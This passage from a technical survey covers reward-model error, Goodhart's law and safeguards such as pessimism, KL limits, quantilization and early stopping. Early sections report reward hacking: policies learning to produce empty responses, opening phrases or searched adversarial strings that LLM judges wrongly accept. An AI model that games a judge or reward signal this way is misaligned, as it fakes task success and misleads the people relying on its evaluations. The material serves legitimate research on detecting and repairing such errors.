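Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although the best policy was only slightly better than before. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the errors and their repair had almost no effect on the benchmark score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, whose average accuracy on two benchmarks was 63.3% both with and without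 adversarial training.

### Judges that accept empty answers

For questions with a known answer, engineers often use a language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. If it wrongly accepts even one response, the largest error is 1, the maximum possible, so the uniform bound guarantees nothing.

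Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such errors by accident when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short opening phrases, which the judge accepted as correct. The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no real content. The table shows how often some of these judges accepted the responses, alongside the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a test of ordinary judging.

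| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The first four judges are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses but differ by a factor of eleven in how often they accept empty ones. (Newer models have since replaced them, and may behave differently.)

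To make the judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on 160,000 labelled responses and 20,000 opening sentences that they cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among them. A judge trained without the opening sentences accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average and 11.5% in the worst case, so training on the labelled responses alone had already removed most of the problem.

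The repair worked only partly in a stronger test. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for short strings that a policy might plausibly produce and that a judge would accept as correct. When they tried strings found on other models against the retrained judge, it accepted at least one for 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. Six general-purpose judges did much worse. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string was accepted for more than 90% of questions.

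Those figures describe a worst case in which the string replaces the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to real but incorrect solutions, the acceptance rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, a specialised judge, and at most 28% for the general-purpose judges.

Li and colleagues also ran ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving the policy any of the strings. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly rewarded at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. Five of ten runs collapsed on one dataset and three of ten on another. After they retrained the judge on strings from the search, none of the 20 runs collapsed. The retraining also removed nearly all the rewards for blank responses, an error that the policies had found by themselves. A larger policy exploited the original judge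 less, but still received between 96 and 191 wrong rewards in each of three runs.

Neither kind of test can replace the other. Omni-Judge accepted many of the strings from the search, but a policy trained on it never produced them and did not collapse. Another specialised judge accepted strings for fewer than 4% of questions, yet all five policies trained on it collapsed. Those policies exploited a different error, in which the judge hallucinated a final answer at the end of an unfinished solution and marked it correct.

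Retraining on more examples does not always help. When Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge on strings found with related models, it stopped accepting those strings, but its error rate on strings from unrelated models stayed at about 30%. Giving equal weight to nine types of string reduced that error rate to 10%. Retraining on 50 strings, mostly of two types, raised it to almost 100%.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

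Engineers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy, which is an average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. How well accuracy predicts the language model's quality seems to depend on how the policy uses the reward.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark that involves picking the one correct answer out of four (a few questions have several correct answers). They then used each model to choose among 16 answers from the same language model. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

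The coverage coefficient K helps to explain this. Best-of-16 sampling can make any answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the language model, so K relative to that model is at most 16. An error on one answer in a million can therefore do little harm under best-of-16, but reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely an answer can become.

Malik and colleagues also trained policies on 17 of the reward models with reinforcement learning, and there the benchmark scores were much less informative about policy quality. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality, all clearly better than the starting policy. But results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. The good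 results are evidence that optimisation often stays where the reward is accurate, but this evidence is weakened because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which would hide any later decline.

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

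*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a score that also took the reasons into account. A model can reach the right verdict on a test question for a reason that fails on other questions, and checking the reasons exposes some of those cases. But part of the contrast may arise simply because all the models gave correct verdicts between 73% and 76% of the time, a range too narrow to predict much.

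## Guarantees that do without uniform accuracy

A single ε must cover the largest error anywhere, including on inputs that a good policy never visits. We can bound the loss even when ε is large if we distrust rewards we know little about, keep the policy close to one we trust, or stop training early.

### Pessimism

Suppose we have an error bar b(s,a) for each state and action, and the learned reward R̂(s,a) is within b(s,a) of the true reward. The bars can be small where data are plentiful. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bar of 1 is always valid, even with no data. A pessimistic method optimises R̂ − b instead of R̂, and we call the resulting policy π_b.

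The pessimistic reward R̂ − b is never higher than R, so the true return of π_b is at least its pessimistic return. That is at least the pessimistic return of π*, because π_b is optimal for R̂ − b. And since R̂ − b is never lower than R − 2b, the pessimistic return of π* falls short of J(π*) by at most twice the discounted sum of its bars. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π_b) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π*(s,a) b(s,a)

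Subtracting b ensures that the reward is never overestimated, so the bound includes only the error bars along the path of π*, not those along the path of π_b. If every error bar equals ε, the bound becomes the familiar 2ε/(1−γ).

The cautious robot that sorted the shelves instead of restacking them was following this rule, with an error bar of 0.80 for restacking and 0.01 for everything else. The bound on its loss is 2, because the best policy never restacks, while a uniform ε of 0.80 would give a bound of 160. But if restacking were worth its learned reward of 0.90, the robot would still sort, and would lose 30 of a possible 90. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

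Pessimism also needs far fewer labels. A uniform error of 0.01 over a million pairs took about 87.5 billion labels, but if the best policy visits only 100 pairs, 8.75 million labels on those pairs are enough. Nobody knows in advance which 100 they are, but the proof holds for any policy in place of π*, so π_b does nearly as well as the best policy that the labels cover.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*) prove a bound of this form for planning from recorded data. Their error bars cover the combined error in the reward and the expected next value. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, and at each step it subtracts the error bars from the estimated values of the actions before choosing one. They attribute the failure of plain maximisation to a spurious correlation, which arises because the same data produce both the errors and the policy,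 so the policy favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

For example, suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while 100 others are worth 0 and appear once each, with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among the 100 is about 2.5, so choosing the action with the highest estimate almost certainly picks a worthless one. Error bars that hold for all 101 actions at once with 95% confidence are about 0.035 for the good action and 3.5 for the others. Subtracting each action's error bar from its estimate leaves about 0.97 for the good action and at most about −1 for the others.

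Tighter error bars reduce the value lost to caution. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) recommends basing the bars on how much outcomes vary rather than on the full range of possible values. If values can reach 100 but outcomes have a standard deviation of 5, the main part of the error bar shrinks by a factor of about 20.

### Pessimism when the data are comparisons

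In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) start with single-step decisions, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They fit the weights to comparisons, draw a confidence region around the fit, and judge each policy by its lowest value under any weights in that region. A policy's value has a large error bar if its features differ from a reference in a direction that the comparisons rarely tested.

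The reference is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If judges compare only answers with features (1,1) and (1,0), the data contain no information about the weight on the first feature. The estimated reward of either answer alone would then have an enormous error bar, although the difference between their rewards may be well known. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

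Their bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the features of the optimal policy. They also construct a problem with four actions where maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss keeps shrinking as n grows.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow more general rewards, including neural networks, as long as the true reward belongs to the chosen class. Judges compare whole runs. The algorithm keeps every reward that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across those rewards. If the reference is the recorded behaviour, the new policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that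 behaviour.

The data need to cover only the policy we want to match, but must cover its whole runs. If the policy takes each of its actions twice as often as they appear in the data, a 100-step run can be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely under the policy as in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is not enough, even when the reward is a sum over steps, because we cannot tell from a verdict on a whole run which steps earned the reward.

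Finding the worst plausible reward for each policy is also hard to compute. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a method that measures uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two plausible rewards, and calls the method intractable for general function classes. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. As a substitute, they point to the common practice of penalising a language model for moving away from its original policy.

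### Choosing among N answers

An error bar can also apply to a whole policy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how to choose a good answer from samples of a base policy π₀, given a reward model whose root-mean-square error under π₀ is e. They measure coverage by C(π), the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π. C(π) is 1 for the base policy and grows as π concentrates on answers π₀ rarely gives.

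By the root-mean-square version of the coverage bound, the mean error under π is at most e√C(π). If we subtract this bound from each policy's learned return and choose the policy with the highest result, the pessimism proof shows that we lose at most 2e√C(π*), which is 0.2 when e = 0.01 and C(π*) = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that for coverage values of at least 16, every method has some problem on which it loses at least e√C(π*)/4, or 0.025 in this example, so no method can do much better in general.

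Best-of-N sampling can match the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and the ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under π₀ is never too large. If only the average ratio is small, it does not match that guarantee. Increasing N past a critical value makes performance worse, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

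Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which accepts or rejects sampled answers to penalise a large C(π). They prove that it achieves the best possible loss up to constant factors, and that drawing more samples does not degrade its performance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, but the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not fall. The user still has to set the strength of the penalty.

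### Limiting the KL divergence

Training for language models more often penalises the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. Call it D. Suppose no error is larger than B in either direction. Moving from π₀ to π shifts a share of probability equal to their total variation distance, and each unit of shifted probability changes the mean error by at most 2B. Pinsker's inequality, which *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses in a similar argument, says that this distance is at most √(D/2). The mean error therefore changes by at most

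2B × √(D/2) = B√(2D)

If training raises the learned reward by G, the true reward rises by at least G − B√(2D). For rewards between 0 and 1, B = 1 is always valid, so the guarantee holds however inaccurate R̂ is. But it is useful only when D is small. At D = 0.02, the true reward is guaranteed to rise if the learned reward rises by more than 0.2. At D = 0.5, the learned reward would have to rise by more than 1, which is impossible.

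For longer tasks, we can apply the same bound to the occupancy distributions and multiply it by 1/(1−γ). Limiting only the change in action probabilities is less reliable, since one different action can lead to a different part of the environment.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound depends on B, and many reward models have no fixed maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can then raise its average learned reward with little KL divergence. Raising the probability of an event from p₀ to a small p adds about p ln(p/p₀) to the divergence. This grows only logarithmically as p₀ shrinks, so a policy can produce an extremely rare answer a small fraction of the time and keep the divergence small. If the answer's learned reward is large enough, that fraction is enough to raise the average.

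This works without limit when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that chance is x⁻³ for x above 1. A policy could raise the chance of exceeding a threshold t from t⁻³ to 10/t without changing the relative probabilities within each side of t.

| Threshold t | Chance under the base policy | New chance | Rise in mean learned reward | KL divergence |
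|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | about 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | about 15 | 0.000034 |

Replacing 10 with a larger number makes the rise as large as we like, while the divergence still approaches zero. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the mean true reward approaches its value under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. None of these results requires the errors to be independent of the true reward.

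The outcome is much better when the tails are light and the errors are independent of the true reward. The policy that best trades the learned reward R̂ against a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(R̂/β), then rescales. Since R̂ is the true reward plus an error, this factor is the product of a true-reward factor and an error factor, and independence means that the error factor does not change the distribution of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, its mean then grows without limit as β shrinks, provided the tails are light enough for an optimum to exist.

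Independence matters a great deal here. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 2 for answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 and are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, yet almost all answers with extremely high learned rewards are mediocre ones with large errors.

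Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found none that would let a policy gain much learned reward with little KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean learned reward by only 0.026.

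A light-tailed score suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings. If the errors are light-tailed, the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between the errors and the true reward.

The heavy-tail theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small divergence exist; training may not find them. If the true reward is bounded, clipping the learned reward to a fixed range rules these policies out, because B is then finite. But clipping can introduce new errors. For example, a trading program with clipped profits would be penalised equally for a moderate loss and a huge one if both fell below the range.

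### Quantilization

Quantilization limits the ratio of each output's probability to its probability under a base policy, instead of limiting the average logarithm of these ratios. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by learned reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, which also divides probability among outputs tied at the cut-off.

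Restricting the base policy to a fraction q of its probability makes each output at most 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base policy)/q

Sampling from the top fraction q of a base policy's outputs, ranked by the learned reward R̂, multiplies the expected value of any nonnegative cost by at most 1/q. This holds even if R̂ ignores the cost completely and every costly output is in the top fraction. For example, if the base policy has an expected cost of 0.001 and we sample from its top 1%, the expected cost is at most 0.1. We can also treat overrating as the cost, meaning the amount by which R̂ exceeds the true reward, or zero where it doesn't. The expected true reward is then at least the expected learned reward minus 1/q times the average overrating under the base policy.

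In the first row of the table, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 made a one-in-a-billion event ten million times as likely. Sampling from the top 1% has a larger KL divergence, about 4.6, but can make that event at most 100 times as likely.

The limit also applies to good outputs. If only one output in a million is excellent, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces one at most once in 10,000 attempts. Making q smaller does not always help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward eventually returns to that of the base policy as we select for ever higher learned rewards. The factor 1/q also compounds if we quantilize each step separately. With q = 0.5, ten steps can make a sequence 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this, but requires a base policy over plans.

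*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. If c is the base policy's expected cost and r is the most we are willing to accept, q should be at least c/r, but the paper says it is unclear how to estimate c or choose r. Everitt and colleagues study quantilizing agents that choose at random among states above a reward threshold, and they also leave open how an agent could set the threshold itself.

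### Stopping before the true return falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use the angle between the true and learned rewards to decide when to stop training. This is the angle in the geometric picture behind STARC, where each policy is a point.

Suppose training moves the point in the direction that raises the learned return fastest. At first the point can move in the learned reward's direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When it reaches the boundary of the set of possible points, it has to turn and follow the boundary. Each turn takes it further from the learned reward's direction, and the true return may eventually start to fall.

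Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the learned and true rewards. A step less than 90° − θ from the direction of the learned reward is within 90° of every true reward the bound allows, so it raises the true return. At a larger angle, the return would fall under at least one of those rewards. The cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ, so the rule is to stop training when the learned return rises, per unit of distance, at less than sin θ times its maximum rate. For θ = 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half the maximum.

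One example is a single choice between three answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and learned rewards of 0.8, 1 and 0. The angle is about 22°, and its sine is 0.37. Training starts with equal probabilities and a mean true reward of 0.6. It moves the probabilities in a straight line until they reach 0.44, 0.56 and 0, where the mean true reward is 0.89. After that, training can increase the learned reward only by shifting probability from the first answer to the second, which raises it at 0.19 times the maximum rate. This is below 0.37, so the rule stops training. Continuing would have lowered the true reward to 0.8.

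If the learned reward had been exactly right, stopping at the same point would have lost 0.09. The rule picks the policy on the training path with the best worst-case return, so it stops as soon as the return under one possible true reward would fall, even if the return under most of the others would still rise.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped environments, using learned rewards at various distances from the true one. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With early stopping, the true return never fell, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. In random MDPs the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

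Setting θ too large only makes training stop too soon, but setting it smaller than the real angle can produce a result as bad as having no rule. Computing occupancies exactly is also impractical in large environments, though engineers can estimate them by running the policy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more data. People then evaluate the true reward, the estimate of θ shrinks, and training continues.

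### What each method needs to know

| Method | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | A valid error bar for every input | Loss is at most twice the discounted bars along π* | Rejects good actions that the data barely cover |
| KL limit | A trusted policy and the largest possible error B | Mean error changes by at most B√(2D) | Allows only small moves |
| Quantilization | The base policy's expected hidden cost | Expected cost rises at most 1/q times | Seldom finds very rare good outputs |
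| Early stopping | An upper bound θ on the angle between the rewards | True return does not fall during training | Often stops too soon |

Pessimism still needs a valid error bar for every input, but the bars do not all have to be small. Valid bars are easy to calculate for a table of labelled pairs. They are much harder to justify for a neural network, because the function can have spikes between the samples. Setting the bar to 1 on every unlabelled input would rule out most new behaviour.

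The angle θ depends on the true reward. Engineers can estimate θ if they have some expensive way to evaluate outcomes, such as expert judgement, but the estimate has to hold for all behaviour that training might produce.

The harm a base policy causes is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because engineers can sample the policy before they optimise anything. If reviewers check 3,000 outputs and find no serious harm, they can be 95% confident that the base policy causes it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs. Sampling from the top 10% would then cause it in less than 1% of outputs, and sampling from the top 1% in less than 10%. These bounds cover only harm that the reviewers can recognise.

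## Does the bound show that a slightly wrong objective is safe to optimise?

The bound suggests a reassuring argument:

1. The learned objective is within ε of the true one everywhere.
2. The system maximises the learned objective.
3. The ceiling on the loss, 2ε/(1−γ), is small beside what is at stake.

It follows that optimising the learned objective loses little value. The argument is valid, and it bears on a common fear. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines the fear that human value is fragile, so optimising an imperfect proxy for it too heavily ends in catastrophe. The theorem refutes the version of this fear in which any error, however small, is ruinous. For a fixed γ below 1, the loss shrinks to zero as ε does, however powerful the optimiser is. At γ = 0.99, a policy that maximises R̂ can lose 50 only if R̂ is wrong by at least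 0.25 somewhere.

But the theorem assumes a small ε. It gives no reason to think that the errors in any actual objective are small.

### Approximation and generalisation

Langlois concludes from the bound in *Bounding Goodhart's Law* that putting the wrong amount of value on the right things loses little, while putting high value on the wrong things can lose a great deal. The usual examples of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, involve the second kind of error. In one well-known story, the British in India offered a bounty for dead snakes, so people began to farm them. In another, Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they made produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

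The bounty is the same for a wild snake as for a farmed one, but killing a farmed snake makes nobody safer, so the error on farmed snakes is the entire bounty. Data from before the bounty would not have revealed this error, because nobody had a reason to farm snakes then. On this view, Goodhart's law concerns generalisation rather than approximation, because the proxy works for the behaviour its designers had in mind but fails completely on the behaviour that optimisation produces.

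The objection also applies to methods that assume the two rewards are close, such as the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, which needs a limit on the angle between them. Closeness depends on how we weight the inputs, which partly answers the objection. The angle takes in all states and actions, including those that nobody has visited yet. Two rewards that give the same values to hunting snakes but different values to farming them look close in the hunters' data, but the angle between them can be large. However, the angle can also be small when two rewards differ on a few important states, if they match on a vast number of unimportant ones. Uniform error uses no weights, so it avoids both problems, but it's much harder to establish that the uniform error is small.

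### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible value. For a system that recommends content, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. People's utility rises with every attribute, but so does a cost. Because the cost is capped, beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one. A robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy can go no higher.

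If this process converges, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest value. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

This may or may not be a disaster, depending on how bad the lowest values are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation pushes utility below any level we care to name if two conditions hold:

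- For every level of utility, the affordable states that reach it form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level. (This condition ignores the lowest possible values.)
- The lowest possible value of some ignored attribute is low enough.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest when each attribute is about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. In Neth's version neither attribute can fall below 0, and the table also includes lower floors.

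| Lowest value of each attribute | Happiness when the proxy peaks | True utility there | Loss | Largest error minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 12.32 | 14.32 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 102.32 | 104.32 |

Between the first row and the last, the robot gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness.

The "arbitrarily bad" result is consistent with the "at most 2ε" bound. Choosing a final state is a single decision, so the loss can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors, and it stays within that gap in every row. The loss can therefore grow without limit only if the error does too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setting allows this because lowering an ignored attribute, with everything else fixed, leaves the proxy unchanged and the state feasible. By compactness, utility must eventually fall below any given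 level, so if the attribute's floor is low enough, the difference between proxy and utility exceeds any fixed ε. Their theorem is thus about proxies with very large errors and does not show that small errors are ruinous.

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies removes the error. Suppose the robot keeps every ignored attribute at its current value, and the proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so ε = 0 there. They concede that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They also propose that people update the proxy as the world changes. Neth objects that their update method requires measuring how much each attribute currently matters, and that people use proxies because they can't measure this.

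### When things can only get so bad

Neth has two objections to the compactness condition itself. First, meeting it doesn't guarantee that optimising the wrong objective does harm. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, and neither can fall below 0, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the condition rules out every utility function that has a lowest possible value. Every feasible state has at least that utility, and if attributes such as happiness have no lower bounds, the set of feasible states is unbounded and so can't be compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem therefore can't apply where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is below 1, because returns then can't fall below 0.

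Neth proposes two other conditions, both of which allow utility to have a lowest value:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best feasible state, some ignored attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

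A world that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty meets both conditions, and maximising happiness lowers its utility from 6 to 4.25.

Actual Balance is plausible for many public goals, since a health service that let every unmeasured aspect of care fall to its minimum would probably be worse than the present one. But neither condition sets a lower bound on the loss, so an objective can leave out something that matters and still be nearly harmless. Suppose beauty matters only a tenth as much as happiness. The best state still contains some beauty, so Minimal Balance holds, but maximising happiness alone loses only about 0.02 out of 4.27. Neth's results concern the end result of optimisation, and he notes that they can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

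### Accurate almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues ask what happens if training guarantees that an agent's values are close to human values, with both measured from 0 to 1, and the agent then optimises the world without limit. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

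The problem remains even if the agent's values agree with human values on a larger share of states. Suppose researchers sample states from a fixed distribution and require that the agent's values rarely differ from human values by more than some tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, some value function passes this test and yet leads to the worst state. Their construction adds a thin spike at the worst state, similar to the spikes that prevented uniform learning of neural networks.

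The result reverses if large errors never occur, instead of occurring rarely. If the two values differ by at most 0.01 in every state and the best state is worth 1, unlimited optimisation leads to a state worth at least 0.98. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about the paper, accepts that a uniform condition rules out the worst cases but argues that guaranteeing one is infeasible. It also acknowledges that the spiked functions are unnatural and that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one.

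An objective with the right attributes can also be unsafe to optimise if it weights them wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent may value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it can always trade one for the other, some wrong weighting will make it give up satisfaction entirely.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that an objective must contain to be safe. The minimum grows as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. An objective with a small uniform error would also have to meet this minimum, as long as the best attainable value is comfortably above the safety threshold.

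The number of bits required varies enormously with the assumptions. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated reward yields about 0.01 (with an allowance for its variability), and an agent could bring about any given outcome in one environment out of a billion. The formula then requires 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is much less than many training sets contain. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures by supposing that describing one good outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective must cover millions or billions of them. Their main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward and argue that such grouping is unlikely to help much, but neither theorem covers a learned reward that generalises across groups.

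### Systems that don't maximise their reward

The theorem covers policies that maximise R̂ or come within a known η of the maximum, but a trained system may do neither. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the belief that training yields a model that optimises its specified objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". It divides the shortfall into three parts, due to the limits of the model, the limits of the data and an incomplete search for the best parameters. None of the parts can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, but in practice all three are positive.

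A small, known shortfall does little harm, but the shortfall after deployment may be much larger than the one measured in training. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and may miss them against other backgrounds.

The household robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its learned reward is exactly right, but during training a lamp was always on in the storeroom, and the robot learned to go to the lit room and work there. In training it behaves optimally. In a house where the lamp is in the kitchen, it cleans forever and loses 9.4, even though ε = 0. The theorem doesn't apply to this robot because it isn't maximising R̂.

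Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI, strong optimisation plausibly makes things worse by default, because nobody can describe the gap between the objective and the intended goal in advance. The harmful cases they cite depend on the gap having a heavier tail than the intended goal, and a gap that is at most ε everywhere has no such tail. Not knowing ε is a good reason to limit optimisation, as they recommend, but it is weak evidence that ε is large.

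Stopping short of full optimisation can also be an advantage. Marklund and colleagues compare their agent with the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. If some of those policies turn out better than others, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough for some proxy to improve on them, provided a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to them. With the same amount of information, full optimisation can be catastrophic.

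### Small beside what?

The last premise requires 2ε/(1−γ) to be small compared with the difference between the best and worst policies' returns, not just with the largest conceivable return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which the bound is small compared with the largest conceivable return but not compared with that difference. The example uses long-run average reward, for which the bound is 2ε.

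An agent starts in a common state that earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching a stepping stone that earns −1. There it can stay, or move on to a goal that earns 100 and then return to the common state. The best policy always moves on and averages 0.97 per step, while the worst stays on the stepping stone and averages −1.

Suppose that R̂ is correct except at the stepping stone, which it scores as +1. Staying there has a learned average of 1 and moving on has 0.99, so an agent that maximises R̂ stays, which is the worst possible policy. The error of 2 is about 2% of the range of rewards, but it is larger than the difference of 1.97 between the best and worst policies.

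People's choices could easily produce such an error. Someone may pick vegetables over ice cream because they want to be healthy, even though they dislike vegetables. If people judge each step partly by where it leads, but the learning method assumes that they judge only its immediate reward, the learned reward will also include some of the value of where the step leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, standard reward learning can recover each state's long-term value instead of its reward. In the example, the stepping stone's learned reward would then be 97 above the common state's, although its true reward is 1 below. Even a learned reward that is 97% true reward and 3% long-term value keeps the agent on the stepping stone forever.
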